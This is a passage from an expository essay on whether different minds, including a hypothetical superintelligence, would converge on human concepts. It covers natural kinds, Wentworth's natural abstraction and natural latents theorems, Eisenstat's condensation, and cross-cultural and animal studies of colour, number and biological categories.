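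In *Knowing and Guessing* (1969), Satosi Watanabe made a similar point by counting. Suppose there are two swans, a duckling and a teapot. Each can be in or out of a group, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible groups, including the empty one and the one that contains everything. Four of these contain both swans, because the duckling and the teapot can each still be in or out. By the same reasoning, exactly four contain the first swan and the teapot, and the same is true of every other pair. With n objects, each pair appears together in 2<sup>n−2</sup> groups.

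Suppose that every possible group of objects corresponds to a property, and that things are alike to the extent that they share properties. A swan is then as much like a teapot as it is like another swan. Watanabe called this the theorem of the ugly duckling. Most of these groups, such as one containing only the first swan and the teapot, aren't worth naming. But ignoring them gives some properties more weight than others, and Watanabe concluded that the weights must come from outside logic.

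Concepts could come from the mind that sorts things into groups, with its particular senses and needs, or from the world. If they come only from the mind, a superintelligence with different needs could sort things in almost any way. If they come mostly from the world, other minds should find many of the same groups useful.

### Natural properties and natural kinds

David Lewis held that the world determines which properties count for more. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he accepted that every group of things, however arbitrary, has a corresponding property, but argued that only a few properties make things genuinely similar. He called these perfectly natural and expected physics to discover them. Mass and electric charge are likely examples. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones, so green is more natural than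 grue. Lewis used the same idea to answer puzzles like Quine's about rabbits and rabbit parts, arguing that an interpretation is better if it gives people's words more natural meanings.

Even if Lewis is right, his theory's implications for which concepts a mind would find useful are unclear. A definition of "dog" in terms of mass and charge would be extremely long, while much shorter definitions pick out scattered collections of particles that nobody has any reason to think about. So the length of a concept's definition in such terms is a poor guide to its usefulness, at least for the concepts people use in daily life.

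Richard Boyd's *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) describes a natural kind as a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. Dogs have fur, four legs, a good sense of smell and a risk of distemper, and these properties occur together because dogs inherit them from other dogs. No single property is essential, so a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog. The mechanism explains why the category helps with prediction. A vet who recognises an animal as a dog can infer hundreds of things she hasn't checked, while a mind without the category would have to learn each of those connections separately. A superintelligence that wanted to make predictions about animals would have the same reason to notice the cluster.

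John Dupré agrees that such similarities are real but thinks there are too many of them to fix a single set of concepts. In *The Disorder of Things* (1993), he defends what he calls promiscuous realism, the view that many ways of classifying the same things are equally real. Botanists traditionally put onions and garlic in the lily family. That grouping doesn't help a cook who sorts plants by flavour or a gardener who wants flowers, but neither they nor the botanists are mistaken. Even biologists disagree among themselves about how to define a species. Some define it as a population whose members interbreed, but this doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, so others use common descent or ecological role.

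If Dupré is right, a superintelligence with different aims could have very different concepts from ours without either side being wrong. Grue would still not be a useful concept, because grue things have nothing in common that would help a cook, a botanist or anyone else. Dupré's pluralism is a good reason to doubt that other minds must have the same concepts as people. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that their concepts would be translatable, since a cook can learn in an afternoon what botanists mean by the lily family.

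### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis replaces the philosophers' talk of similarity with a claim about information. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposes that the physical world "abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, the information relevant far away from the system has far fewer dimensions than the system itself. The hypothesis also holds that these low-dimensional summaries are exactly the high-level objects and concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use approximately the same ones to reason about the world.

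A metal gear consists of a vast number of vibrating atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do requires only the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth cites chaos as a major reason so few details matter at a distance. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, a tiny uncertainty about their positions grows until the positions are unpredictable. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same, so they are the only quantities anyone can usefully track.

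Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that small summaries of this kind exist for most systems. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries. He regards the first two claims as empirical and the third as more mathematical, though he expects it to need experiments too.

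Each claim could be true without the others. The world might contain many convenient summaries, of which people have noticed only a few. Different minds might converge on the angle of a gear even if many human concepts, such as heirloom, are peculiar to us. The argument from chaos supports only the first claim. It explains why the positions of individual balls are not worth tracking, but not why a mind that sees the balls would think of energy.

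In a 2023 critique of Wentworth's programme, the AI safety researchers Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner divide the claim about minds further. For it to hold, most minds would have to draw their concepts from the same small pool, and the concepts in that pool would have to be fairly distinct. Suppose one mind tracks a gear's speed of rotation, ω, and its temperature, T. Another might track only some combination such as ω<sup>α</sup>T<sup>β</sup>, with any values of α and β. If these combinations were all equally good, each mind could settle on a slightly different one, and few concepts would match exactly.

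A general-purpose mind would also have to be able to learn any natural abstraction. Otherwise people and a superintelligence could both use natural abstractions but share hardly any. The lowlanders' quick grasp of snow suggests that humans can learn many abstractions they currently lack. But Chan, Lang and Jenner allow that some may be too complex for a human brain.

### When one mind's concepts determine another's

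A mathematical result about translation supports part of this programme. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions but explain them differently. Each agent's model has its own latent variables, which are unobserved quantities posited to explain the observations. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

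The argument starts with at least two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which could be two regions of a gas at a steady temperature. In that example, Alice's latent variable Λ is the temperature. Λ has to satisfy two conditions.

Mediation means that the parts are independent given Λ: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Two regions of the gas are correlated because fast molecules in one suggest fast molecules in the other. But for someone who already knows the temperature, the molecules in one region provide no further information about those in the other.

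Redundancy means that each part alone determines Λ. A thermometer in either region gives the same reading, so Alice can find the temperature from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both conditions a natural latent.

Bob's latent variable only needs to satisfy mediation, meaning it must explain everything the two parts have in common. Alice can learn the temperature from either region, so the temperature is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must contain it. The central theorem is that any variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. Alice's natural latent is therefore a function of Bob's latent, but the reverse need not hold, because Bob may keep track of much more.

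Wentworth and Lorell show that Alice needs the redundancy condition for her guarantee to hold whatever latent variable Bob chooses. Bob could use the first region itself, molecule by molecule, as his latent variable. This satisfies mediation trivially, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. For the guarantee to cover this case, Alice must be able to recover her variable from X₁ alone. Bob could use X₂ instead, so she must also be able to recover it from X₂ alone. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each determines the other, so they are the same apart from their labels.

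The theorem also applies to the Martian super-physicists who follow every particle. Their description of a gas includes everything that its regions share, so it determines the temperature. The theorem guarantees that this translation exists, but not that the Martians ever calculate the temperature or use the concept. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many minds to use natural latents, though they present this as an intuitive expectation and do not prove it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts are related, so a system that can pass along only limited information has a reason to use it.

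#### A worked example with a coin

Suppose a factory makes coins whose bias, the probability of landing heads, is always a multiple of 0.1. Alice and Bob flip one of these coins 1,000 times without knowing its bias, which is 0.6. They treat the first 500 flips as X₁ and the last 500 as X₂. Alice's latent variable is the bias rounded to the nearest tenth, which loses no information because the bias is already a multiple of 0.1.

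Mediation holds exactly, because flips of a coin with a known bias are independent. Alice tests redundancy by rounding the share of heads in one half to the nearest tenth. She gets 0.6 if that half has between about 275 and 325 heads, which happens about 98% of the time. Redundancy therefore holds almost perfectly, and the rounded bias is very nearly a natural latent. Bob may describe the coin by the position of a lump of lead inside it. If his variable explains everything the two halves have in common, he can work out Alice's number from it with very little uncertainty.

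Now let each batch consist of only ten flips. Mediation still holds exactly, because it doesn't depend on the number of flips. But Alice recovers 0.6 from a batch only if it contains exactly six heads, which happens about 25% of the time. Redundancy therefore fails, and the guarantee no longer holds. Bob could use the first ten results as his latent variable. He would learn nothing more about the first batch from the second, so he meets his condition, but nobody could reliably work out the bias from those ten results.

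In practice, no two regions of a gas give exactly the same temperature, so a theorem that required perfect redundancy would apply to almost nothing. Wentworth and Lorell measure how far redundancy fails by entropy, here the uncertainty left about Alice's variable after seeing a single part. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If that uncertainty is at most ε<sub>red</sub> for each of two parts, and mediation fails by at most ε<sub>med</sub>, then someone who knows Bob's variable has at most ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub> bits of uncertainty about Alice's. So if the conditions fail only slightly, translation also fails only slightly.

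In the coin example, suppose that all eleven possible biases, from 0 to 1, were equally likely beforehand. Alice then starts with about 3.5 bits of uncertainty. After 500 flips, she has a few hundredths of a bit left, so the limit on what is lost in translation, which is twice her remaining uncertainty, is less than a tenth of a bit. After ten flips, she still has about 2 bits left. The limit is then about 4 bits, which is more than she started with, so it is useless.

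If the factory could make a coin with any bias, two halves that both show 62% heads would share some information that the rounded figure of 0.6 leaves out, so mediation would hold only approximately. Alice could improve mediation by rounding to the nearest hundredth, but this would weaken redundancy because 500 flips often give the wrong hundredth. A concept has to be detailed enough to explain what the parts share and coarse enough to be recovered from each part, and there may be no level of detail that does both well.

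Wentworth and Lorell use a coin that can have any bias. Their redundant variable is the median of 1,000 flips, which shows whether the coin mostly lands heads. Another batch of 1,000 flips leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this median, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The median does not determine the bias, because biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both produce mostly heads, so it is redundant but not a mediator. A mind that knew only medians would have a coarser concept than a mind that knew biases. The second mind could easily translate the coarser concept, but the first could not translate the concept of bias.

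### Condensation

The theorem concerns one latent variable at a time, whereas people have many concepts at different levels of generality. The mathematician Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, set out in a 2025 paper, concerns a whole system of latent variables. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks. Each notebook has tags showing which questions it helps to answer. Once a visitor has asked all her questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The notebooks are better organised if the clerk has to carry less text.

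A library might have one notebook on fluid mechanics and another on population dynamics, both of which use differential equations. If each notebook included its own explanation of them, the clerk would have to carry the explanation twice for a visitor with questions about both subjects. A third notebook on differential equations, with both tags, avoids this. The library benefits from separating out what the subjects share because visitors can ask several questions at once. Ordinary compression, by contrast, squeezes all the information together and may leave no part readable by itself. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski calls the advantage of the notebooks "local relevance", meaning that one can answer a typical question by consulting a small part of the whole.

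In the probabilistic version, the answers are the given variables and the notebooks are latent variables. Together, the latents must contain enough information to reconstruct the givens. *Elementary condensation* (2026) illustrates this with three words. A concept can be about any one of the words, any two or all three, so there are seven possible scopes. The topic "animals" might have all three words in its scope, but it doesn't determine whether the second word is "cat" or "dog", so another concept must supply that detail. A system of latents is a perfect condensation if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches exactly as much information as the answers contain.

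Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same givens must correspond. For any group of questions, the notebooks in one library that are tagged with all of those questions, and possibly others, determine the contents of the matching notebooks in the other library, and vice versa. When the condensations are only approximately perfect, some information may be in neighbouring notebooks, so recovering it may require a slightly larger set.

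Eisenstat's result requires both minds to organise their information well, whereas in the natural latents result, Alice's guarantee covers any Bob whose latent explains what the parts have in common, even if his model is badly organised. But Eisenstat's result covers many concepts at once, including those that concern only some of the observations. A natural latent corresponds to the special case in which a single notebook contains everything that the questions have in common.

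The agreement can also be looser than a one-to-one match between concepts. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes conditions under which each latent in one system should have exactly one counterpart in the other. These conditions require the latents to affect clearly different sets of observations. Without that separation, one can conclude at most that each latent in one system is determined by a small set of latents in the other.

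His example of the looser kind is a random walk, in which someone repeatedly steps left or right at random. One agent might summarise a walk of 100 steps by the positions after steps 25, 50 and 75, then fill in the gaps with further positions. Another might choose steps 30, 48 and 70. Neither choice is better. Each agent can estimate one of the other's positions from a few of its own, but none of their positions correspond exactly. If much of the world were like this, people could translate a superintelligence's concepts, but they would need several of their own to express each one.

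### How far the premises hold

These results apply to real minds only as far as their assumptions do. Both theories assume that the two minds model the same observables and divide them into the same parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner show that the choice of parts can determine whether a natural latent exists. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 or both near −1, each with a little random movement of its own. Either particle's position shows which side they are on, so the side is redundant information and a natural latent. The same situation can be described by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them. The centre of mass shows the side, but the distance reflects only the random movement. These two quantities share no information, so the natural latent disappears, even though both descriptions contain exactly the same information about the particles.

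This is Goodman's problem again. You can work out each description from the other, and whether there is a natural latent depends on which one a mind starts with. Wentworth replies that physics provides a preferred description, because things mainly affect what is close to them. A creature's senses deliver information about particular places, and nothing would naturally mix the states of five distant patches of space. Jenner was sceptical, since physicists use centres of mass all the time. Wentworth's reply is most convincing for minds that learn through something like eyes, and less so for a system that learns from share prices or medical records, where it is often unclear what "close" would mean.

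Even a familiar concept can fail the test under one division and pass it under another. The number of eggs in a box is not redundant across the eggs, because nobody can tell it from a single egg, but it is redundant across two photographs of the box. Minsky's argument for convergence was strongest for number, yet even number passes the test only after somebody has chosen suitable observables, so which concepts the theory identifies still depends heavily on that choice. Wentworth and Lorell say that they assume an agreed division. The theorem is sound under that assumption, but it does not show that a superintelligence would divide things as people do.

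The natural latents theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world. Its allowance for error covers mediation and redundancy, but not differences between the agents' predictions. A superintelligence and a competent person might agree closely enough about the temperature of a room or the time of high tide. But if the superintelligence could forecast rain three weeks ahead, it would disagree with every meteorologist about that rain, and the theorem would not apply to the concepts behind its forecast, which are the ones most likely to be alien.

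Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the result to check whether their concepts will survive a change of theory. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a later theory explains everything that connects them, then a natural latent of the old theory will be a function of the new theory's latents. Similarly, if our concepts are natural latents, we could expect to recover them from a superintelligence's model wherever our predictions were already right. We could translate its concepts into ours only if its latents were natural and ours explained everything that connects the observations. People will often fail to meet the second condition.

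Lastly, the world has to contain variables of the right kind. Wentworth and Lorell show that two observables have an exact natural latent only if they are independent given some quantity that can be calculated with certainty from either one. Many useful concepts do not meet this condition. Tall parents tend to have tall children, and shared genes explain much of the connection, but nobody can work out a family's genes from one person's height. The genes would be a much better candidate for a natural latent if the observables were DNA samples. Biologists believed in hereditary factors long before they could take such samples, so a concept can be valuable to science even if it fails the redundancy condition for all the data scientists have.

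Condensation has a similar problem. Demski explains that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. Suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin and Cath writes down whether the results match. Any two of these three facts are independent, so a shared notebook would have nothing to contain, and each fact needs its own one-bit notebook. But any two of the facts determine the third, so when a visitor asks about all three, the clerk carries three bits for answers that contain only two. Adding a shared notebook would make the clerk carry too much for a visitor with a simpler question.

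Eisenstat is cautious about how much of the world his strongest conditions cover. His main worked example uses dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of a few rolls, and he would like examples that are "a bit less artificial". He also sees reasons to think that many natural cases, such as the colours at different points in a visual scene, will not meet even a more general version of the conditions. One difficulty is that knowing a tree's shape well requires looking at its branches, so information about the tree does not separate cleanly from information about a branch unless the tree is much larger than the branch. This is a serious gap, because one would most expect everyday concepts such as "tree" to come from visual scenes.

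In 2023, some of Wentworth's main results concerned infinite limits, such as the information that remains after passing through an endless chain of intermediate systems. Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that useful concepts do not persist that far. The rotation of a gear, for example, matters a few feet away but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy. They also found that several claims about redundancy had only rough proofs. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed to handle finite cases. The 2025 theorem does, with full proofs and explicit error bounds, so it largely answers both objections for the claims it covers.

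It does not answer their objection about representation. One variable can be a function of another and still be very hard to calculate from it. For example, the product of two primes determines both of them, but if the primes are large enough, nobody knows a practical way to recover them on an ordinary computer. Our concepts could likewise be present in a superintelligence's internal states but impractical to extract. Wentworth accepted this point and said that he was working on it. Condensation doesn't solve the problem either, because Demski's clerks can follow any instructions without penalty, however long the calculation.

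*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives a partial answer for language models. Its mathematical model treats concepts as latent variables that generate both a text and the next word. If the data are diverse enough, a model trained to predict the next word will learn representations that are approximately a linear transformation of the concepts' log probabilities, given the text so far. But the result assumes that a set of concepts produced the text, and concerns only whether a network can recover them. It leaves open whether a mind that learned from something other than human writing would find the same concepts.

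The critics' last complaint was that Wentworth called his hypothesis empirical but had published no major test of it. In 2021, he had planned to simulate physical systems in detail, calculate which information was relevant at a distance, and check whether it matched the concepts that humans use and trained networks learn. He hoped eventually to build an instrument that people could point at any environment to find the concepts in it. When Chan, Lang and Jenner complained in 2023, he replied that he had run some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he cared more about finding the right theory than about producing a defensible result. His paper with Lorell contains no new experiments. Its evidence that minds converge is how quickly babies learn words and other researchers' comparisons of neural networks.

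## How far people and animals share concepts

Theorems about latent variables give conditions under which two minds' concepts must match, but don't establish how often real minds meet them. The best evidence on that comes from comparing native speakers of different languages, and people with other animals. Colour and number are the most closely studied cases, with very different results. Languages divide up colour in many ways, but most of these are similar. Some languages have no words for exact numbers above two or three, while those that do count have much the same numbers.

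### Colour words

The visible spectrum is continuous, so nothing in the light marks where green ends and blue begins. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), the anthropologist Brent Berlin and the linguist Paul Kay nevertheless argued that languages put such boundaries in similar places. They tested speakers of 20 languages with coloured chips and considered only basic colour terms. *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* explains that a basic term is a single word that comes readily to mind, doesn't name a shade of another colour and, unlike "blonde", applies to many kinds of object. Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw on the same eleven categories and add them in a mostly fixed order. A language with two terms separates light from dark. The third term is for red, and terms for green, yellow and blue come later.

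Many of these speakers lived near San Francisco and also spoke English, which could have made their answers more alike. Kay and others therefore organised a much larger study, described in Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey*. Speakers of 110 unwritten languages, an average of 24 per language, each named the colours of 330 chips. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, found the centre of each colour category in these languages. They then made 1,000 artificial data sets by rotating each language's categories around the hue circle by a random amount. The real centres were closer together across languages than those in any artificial set.

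The psychologists Debi Roberson, Ian Davies and Jules Davidoff think culture matters more than this suggests. They studied the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, whose language has five basic colour terms. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* describes one Berinmo category that covers most of green and blue, and another that covers parts of green, yellow and orange. In a study published in 2000, Roberson and her colleagues showed people a coloured chip, took it away and asked them to pick it out from two similar ones. English speakers did better when the two chips were on opposite sides of the boundary between blue and green. Berinmo speakers did no better across that boundary, but they did do better across the boundary between their own two categories. In 2005, the researchers reported a similar effect among the Himba of Namibia, who use one word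 for both green and blue. The Himba can see the difference between green and blue, but their words seem to affect which colour differences they remember.

Kay and Regier replied in 2007 that the Berinmo boundaries are close to those of other languages with five colour terms, including unrelated ones. Both sides could be right if culture determines how many colour categories a language has and roughly where they meet, but only within limits set by something common to all people.

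Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, explain these limits as a compromise between simple words and precise ones. A speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and the listener guesses the colour. With only one colour word, the listener learns nothing. With a separate word for each of 330 equally common chips, the speaker would need about 8.4 bits of information per colour. Eleven words never need more than about 3.5 bits, and they are still precise enough for most purposes. In the theory, the best language minimises

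F = I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

where I(M; W) is the information that words carry about what the speaker has in mind, which measures complexity, and I(W; U) is the information they carry about the actual colour, which measures accuracy. The number β sets how much accuracy is worth.

All the languages Zaslavsky and colleagues analysed came close to the best possible compromise, with β only slightly above 1. For each language, they made 39 alternatives by shifting its whole naming system around the hue circle. In 93% of cases, the real system came closer to the best compromise than all 39 alternatives. As β rises, the ideal system gains categories in roughly Berlin and Kay's order, though the theory wrongly predicts that yellow comes before black, white and red. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* reproduced the main result with its own version of the model.

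The theory needs an estimate of how often people talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived one from the naming data and checked it on languages they had left out. When they instead assumed that all colours come up equally often, the languages still looked efficient, but the shapes of their categories fitted the theory much less well. The average mismatch rose from 0.18 to 0.39, where 0 is a perfect match.

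Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found similarly efficient naming in neural networks that played a colour game, so efficiency doesn't seem to require a human brain. But two systems can be equally efficient and have different categories. The calculation for human languages uses a measure of how different colours look to people. Bees see ultraviolet but not red, so an efficient colour vocabulary for bees would have quite different boundaries.

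Human colour words can also be much less settled than those of English. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (2016), Lindsey, Brown and colleagues studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. Hadza speakers had no name for many of the colours they saw and rarely agreed on the names they did use. When the researchers compared individuals' word use, they found the colour categories common in other languages only in rudimentary form.

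### Exact numbers

People can often see that one flock of birds is larger than another without counting. It is less clear whether anyone can think of exactly seven birds without a word for seven. The Pirahã, who live in the Brazilian Amazon, have at most a few words for quantities. The psychologist Peter Gordon laid out small objects and asked Pirahã adults to lay out the same number. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), he reported that they were accurate up to two or three. Above that, their answers were usually close but not exact, and their errors grew with the number of objects.

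Michael Frank and colleagues tested Pirahã speakers' understanding of number in *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008). When the researchers added objects one at a time, speakers used the word "hói" for a single object, as if it meant "one". When the researchers started with ten objects and took them away, speakers used it for as many as six, so it probably means something like "few". In a second experiment, 14 Pirahã adults could match a visible row of spools with the same number of balloons almost perfectly. They made more mistakes when the researchers hid the spools or dropped nuts one by one into a can. Frank and colleagues concluded that people can recognise exact equality without number words, but need the words to keep track of exact quantities in memory.

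Caleb Everett and Keren Madora disputed this in 2012. They repeated the test in another Pirahã village, where people made mistakes even when the row was in full view. Madora had previously taught some number words in the village that Frank's team visited, which might explain the better results there. It is therefore still unclear whether the Pirahã have a concept of exact equality before anyone teaches them to count.

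The Mundurukú, another Amazonian people, have number words up to about five and use the larger ones loosely. Pierre Pica and colleagues (2004) tested 55 of them and compared them with French speakers. The Mundurukú were nearly as good as the French at telling which of two clouds of 20 to 80 dots had more dots. They had much more trouble with exact subtraction, such as watching six dots go into a can and four come out, then saying how many remained. The answer was never more than two, so they had a word for it, but their accuracy fell as the starting number grew.

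The Pirahã have the same brains as other people but seem to have lived for generations without counting. This is evidence against Minsky's claim that any mind that tries simple procedures first will soon find counting. His other point, that arithmetic is hard to alter slightly, holds up better. Languages construct their numerals differently (the French for 80 is "four twenties"), but people who count exactly get the same numbers. So even if every mind that adopts a concept must adopt the same version of it, some capable minds may never adopt it.

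### Plants and animals

When the biologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in the mountains of New Guinea, he distinguished 137 species, and local people had 136 names for them. Neither had learned the classification from the other. Brent Berlin found a looser match when he studied the plant names of Tzeltal Maya speakers in Mexico with the botanists Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven. They reported in a 1974 book that about three fifths of 471 basic Tzeltal plant groups each matched a single botanical species, while most of the others combined several.

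The anthropologist Scott Atran and his colleagues asked Itza' Maya villagers in Guatemala and students in Michigan to sort mammals from their own region. In *The Tree of Life* (1997), they reported that the villagers' and students' sortings matched the scientific classification about equally well. People who depend on a forest could have sorted animals quite differently from people who mostly read about them, so this result is good evidence that the animals themselves constrain the sorting. It also fits Boyd's idea that natural kinds are clusters of properties which inheritance keeps together.

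The agreement weakens for broader groups. The Itza' count bats as birds. The Kalam of New Guinea do too, but they leave out the cassowary, a large flightless bird. English speakers likewise group oaks with pines as trees, although an oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. "Tree" describes a way of growing that many lineages evolved separately, so the category is a poor guide to ancestry, but it is useful to anyone who wants shade or timber. *Symmetry in category systems across languages* also reports the criticism that the usual list of such broad groups omits many that matter to people for ecological or economic reasons.

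People's needs also affect the narrower groups. In another study from 1997, Douglas Medin, Atran and colleagues asked American tree experts to sort tree species. The botanists largely followed scientific families, while the landscapers often grouped trees by how they would use them. People who sort animals the same way may still reason differently about them. The Michigan students thought a disease was more likely to affect all mammals if it affected two very different species. The Itza' relied more on what they knew of the forest, such as how the disease might pass from one animal to another.

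### What translated words have in common

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) covered far more of the vocabulary in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, comparing 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They represented each word as a list of numbers that a computer had learned from the words appearing near it in Wikipedia articles. To compare "beautiful" with the French "beau", they found the 100 words closest in meaning to "beautiful", translated them into French, and measured how well the words' closeness to "beautiful" correlated with their translations' closeness to "beau". They did the same from French to English and averaged the two correlations. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match.

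Number words, kinship terms and words for periods of time had the highest scores, with examples between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "branch" 0.12. These scores are best judged against the average of only 0.53 that Thompson and colleagues found when they compared English with English from a different collection of texts. Concrete words scored no higher than abstract ones, which is surprising if words simply label things that everyone can see. Languages matched more closely when their speakers had similar cultures, even after allowing for geography and shared linguistic history.

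Other methods give somewhat different answers. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) compared 35 languages and found that concrete meanings do vary less than abstract ones. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) described words in 53 languages by how closely they relate to 13 basic aspects of experience, such as colour, taste, number and emotion. The average similarity between languages was 0.63 on this measure, against 0.33 using Thompson and colleagues' method of comparing each word's nearest neighbours. Some of the remaining differences were associated with climate. How similar two languages appear therefore depends heavily on which relations between words are compared.

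All these methods measure what people say about things, not how they sort them. A Finn and a Spaniard could agree on which things are branches and still write about branches in different contexts. In Shea's terms, low scores may reflect different conceptions of the same thing. When Thompson and colleagues compared their scores with people's judgments of how well Dutch and English words translate each other, the correlation for individual words was only 0.33. So a low score for one word is weak evidence that two languages have different concepts, although the general link with culture is harder to dismiss.

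Brain scans allow a comparison that depends less on how people write. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* trained a program to recognise which of 28 concepts an English speaker was thinking about and tested it on a speaker it had not seen. It scored 0.74 on average, where guessing gives 0.5. Between English and Mandarin speakers, the program did well on "force" (0.83) and "multiplication" (0.82) but no better than guessing on "probability" (0.49).

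### Two speakers of one language

People who share a language also differ more than they realise. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 people in the United States questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions about a single animal or politician, twice each. They gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so most weren't guessing. But two people chosen at random agreed only half the time.

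Marti and colleagues then grouped people with similar patterns of answers, using a statistical method that adds a new group only if it explains the data well enough. Treating each group as having its own version of the concept, they found 5 to 13 versions for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a version was 14–70% for animals and 13–33% for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether adjectives like "graceful" applied, gave similar numbers of versions. Participants in the first experiment usually expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, even on questions where hardly anyone did.

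By the strictest test, sorting cases in the same way, the Americans in the study mostly do share a concept of a penguin. Nobody asked them to decide which birds are penguins, but they would probably have agreed almost completely. They differ over which features matter when they compare penguins with other things, and some of the questions were odd enough that people may have had no settled view before they answered. Their answers therefore don't show that Americans have a dozen incompatible concepts of a penguin. Two people with these differences can still talk about penguins well enough, so a machine could presumably differ from us about as much as we differ from one another without being hard to understand.

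### Pigeons, monkeys and bees

Animals are a harder test, because they have no language from which to pick up human categories. In 1964, the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons with more than 1,200 photographs. The pigeons got food for pecking at pictures that contained a person and none for pecking at the others. The people varied in age, clothing, position and size, and some were partly hidden. The pigeons learned to tell the two kinds of picture apart, even in photographs they had never seen. In later experiments, pigeons learned to pick out trees, bodies of water, and fish in underwater photographs, although pigeons have no need to recognise fish underwater.

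The first pigeons may not have had the concept of a person, because many different rules could have fitted the pictures, just as "green" and "grue" both fit the emeralds seen so far. Michael D'Amato and Paul Van Sant ran into this problem in 1988, when they taught monkeys to separate slides that showed people from slides that did not. The monkeys sorted new slides well, but they classed a slice of watermelon and a hyena carrying a dead flamingo as people. They seem to have relied partly on patches of red.

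Even perfect sorting wouldn't show that a pigeon shares a human concept, because a mind can reuse a concept in other ways. Someone who recognises a person can expect speech, wonder what the person wants or infer that they had parents. The pigeon only has to peck, so like Dennett's simple thermostat, it may have an internal state that corresponds to the right things in one setting and does little else. The trainer has also chosen the category, so rewarding a pigeon for finding trees can show that it can learn a human category, but not that it would have formed that category by itself.

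Researchers have tried to avoid the first problem by testing relations, which an animal can't detect by looking for a particular patch or shape. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* describes the first such experiment on bees. A bee saw a colour at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, then a colour on each of the two arms inside. The arm with the matching colour had sugar solution. The experimenters then replaced the colours with black-and-white gratings that these bees had never seen, and the bees still chose the match. Other bees learned to choose the one that was different. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* adds that bees could transfer the matching rule from one sense to another, which no experiment had shown in non-human primates.

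There is a simpler explanation for this, although it looks much more like an abstract concept. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain* models a bee whose brain cells respond less strongly to something it has just met. Such a bee could learn that a weak response leads to sugar and pick the matching arm without representing any relation between the two things. The model learns the task about as fast as real bees do. People can use sameness to count, to swap one part for another or to recognise that two stories have the same plot, but nobody has shown that bees can do anything like this.

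### The Umwelt

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll wanted to know what an animal notices when left to itself, rather than which human categories it can learn in experiments. He used the German word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that a species' senses and needs let it register. His best-known example, in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934), is the tick. A female tick waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which comes from the skin of mammals, and then lets go. If it lands on something warm, it looks for a spot without much hair and starts to feed. Hardly anything else in the forest affects what the tick does.

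The tick treats a deer, a dog and a hiker as one kind of thing. This grouping reflects real similarities, since mammals share warmth, blood and the smell the tick detects, but it is much coarser than ours. The tick relies on a few chemical and thermal signals and has no idea what an animal is. Uexküll also describes an oak that is timber to a forester, shelter among the roots to a fox and a safe perch to an owl. Each responds to real features of the tree but has no use for most of what the others notice. Dupré makes the same point about cooks and botanists, who, unlike the fox and the owl, can explain their classifications to each other.

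People with different senses can still share concepts. Fu and colleagues cite evidence that the brain's organisation of meaning is partly the same in people born blind as in sighted people. Blind people can also learn from conversation that blood and tomatoes are both red and that red is closer to orange than to blue. They cannot see whether something is red, but they can use the word in much of their reasoning. A mind with unfamiliar senses might similarly acquire many of our concepts if, unlike a tick, it could talk to us.

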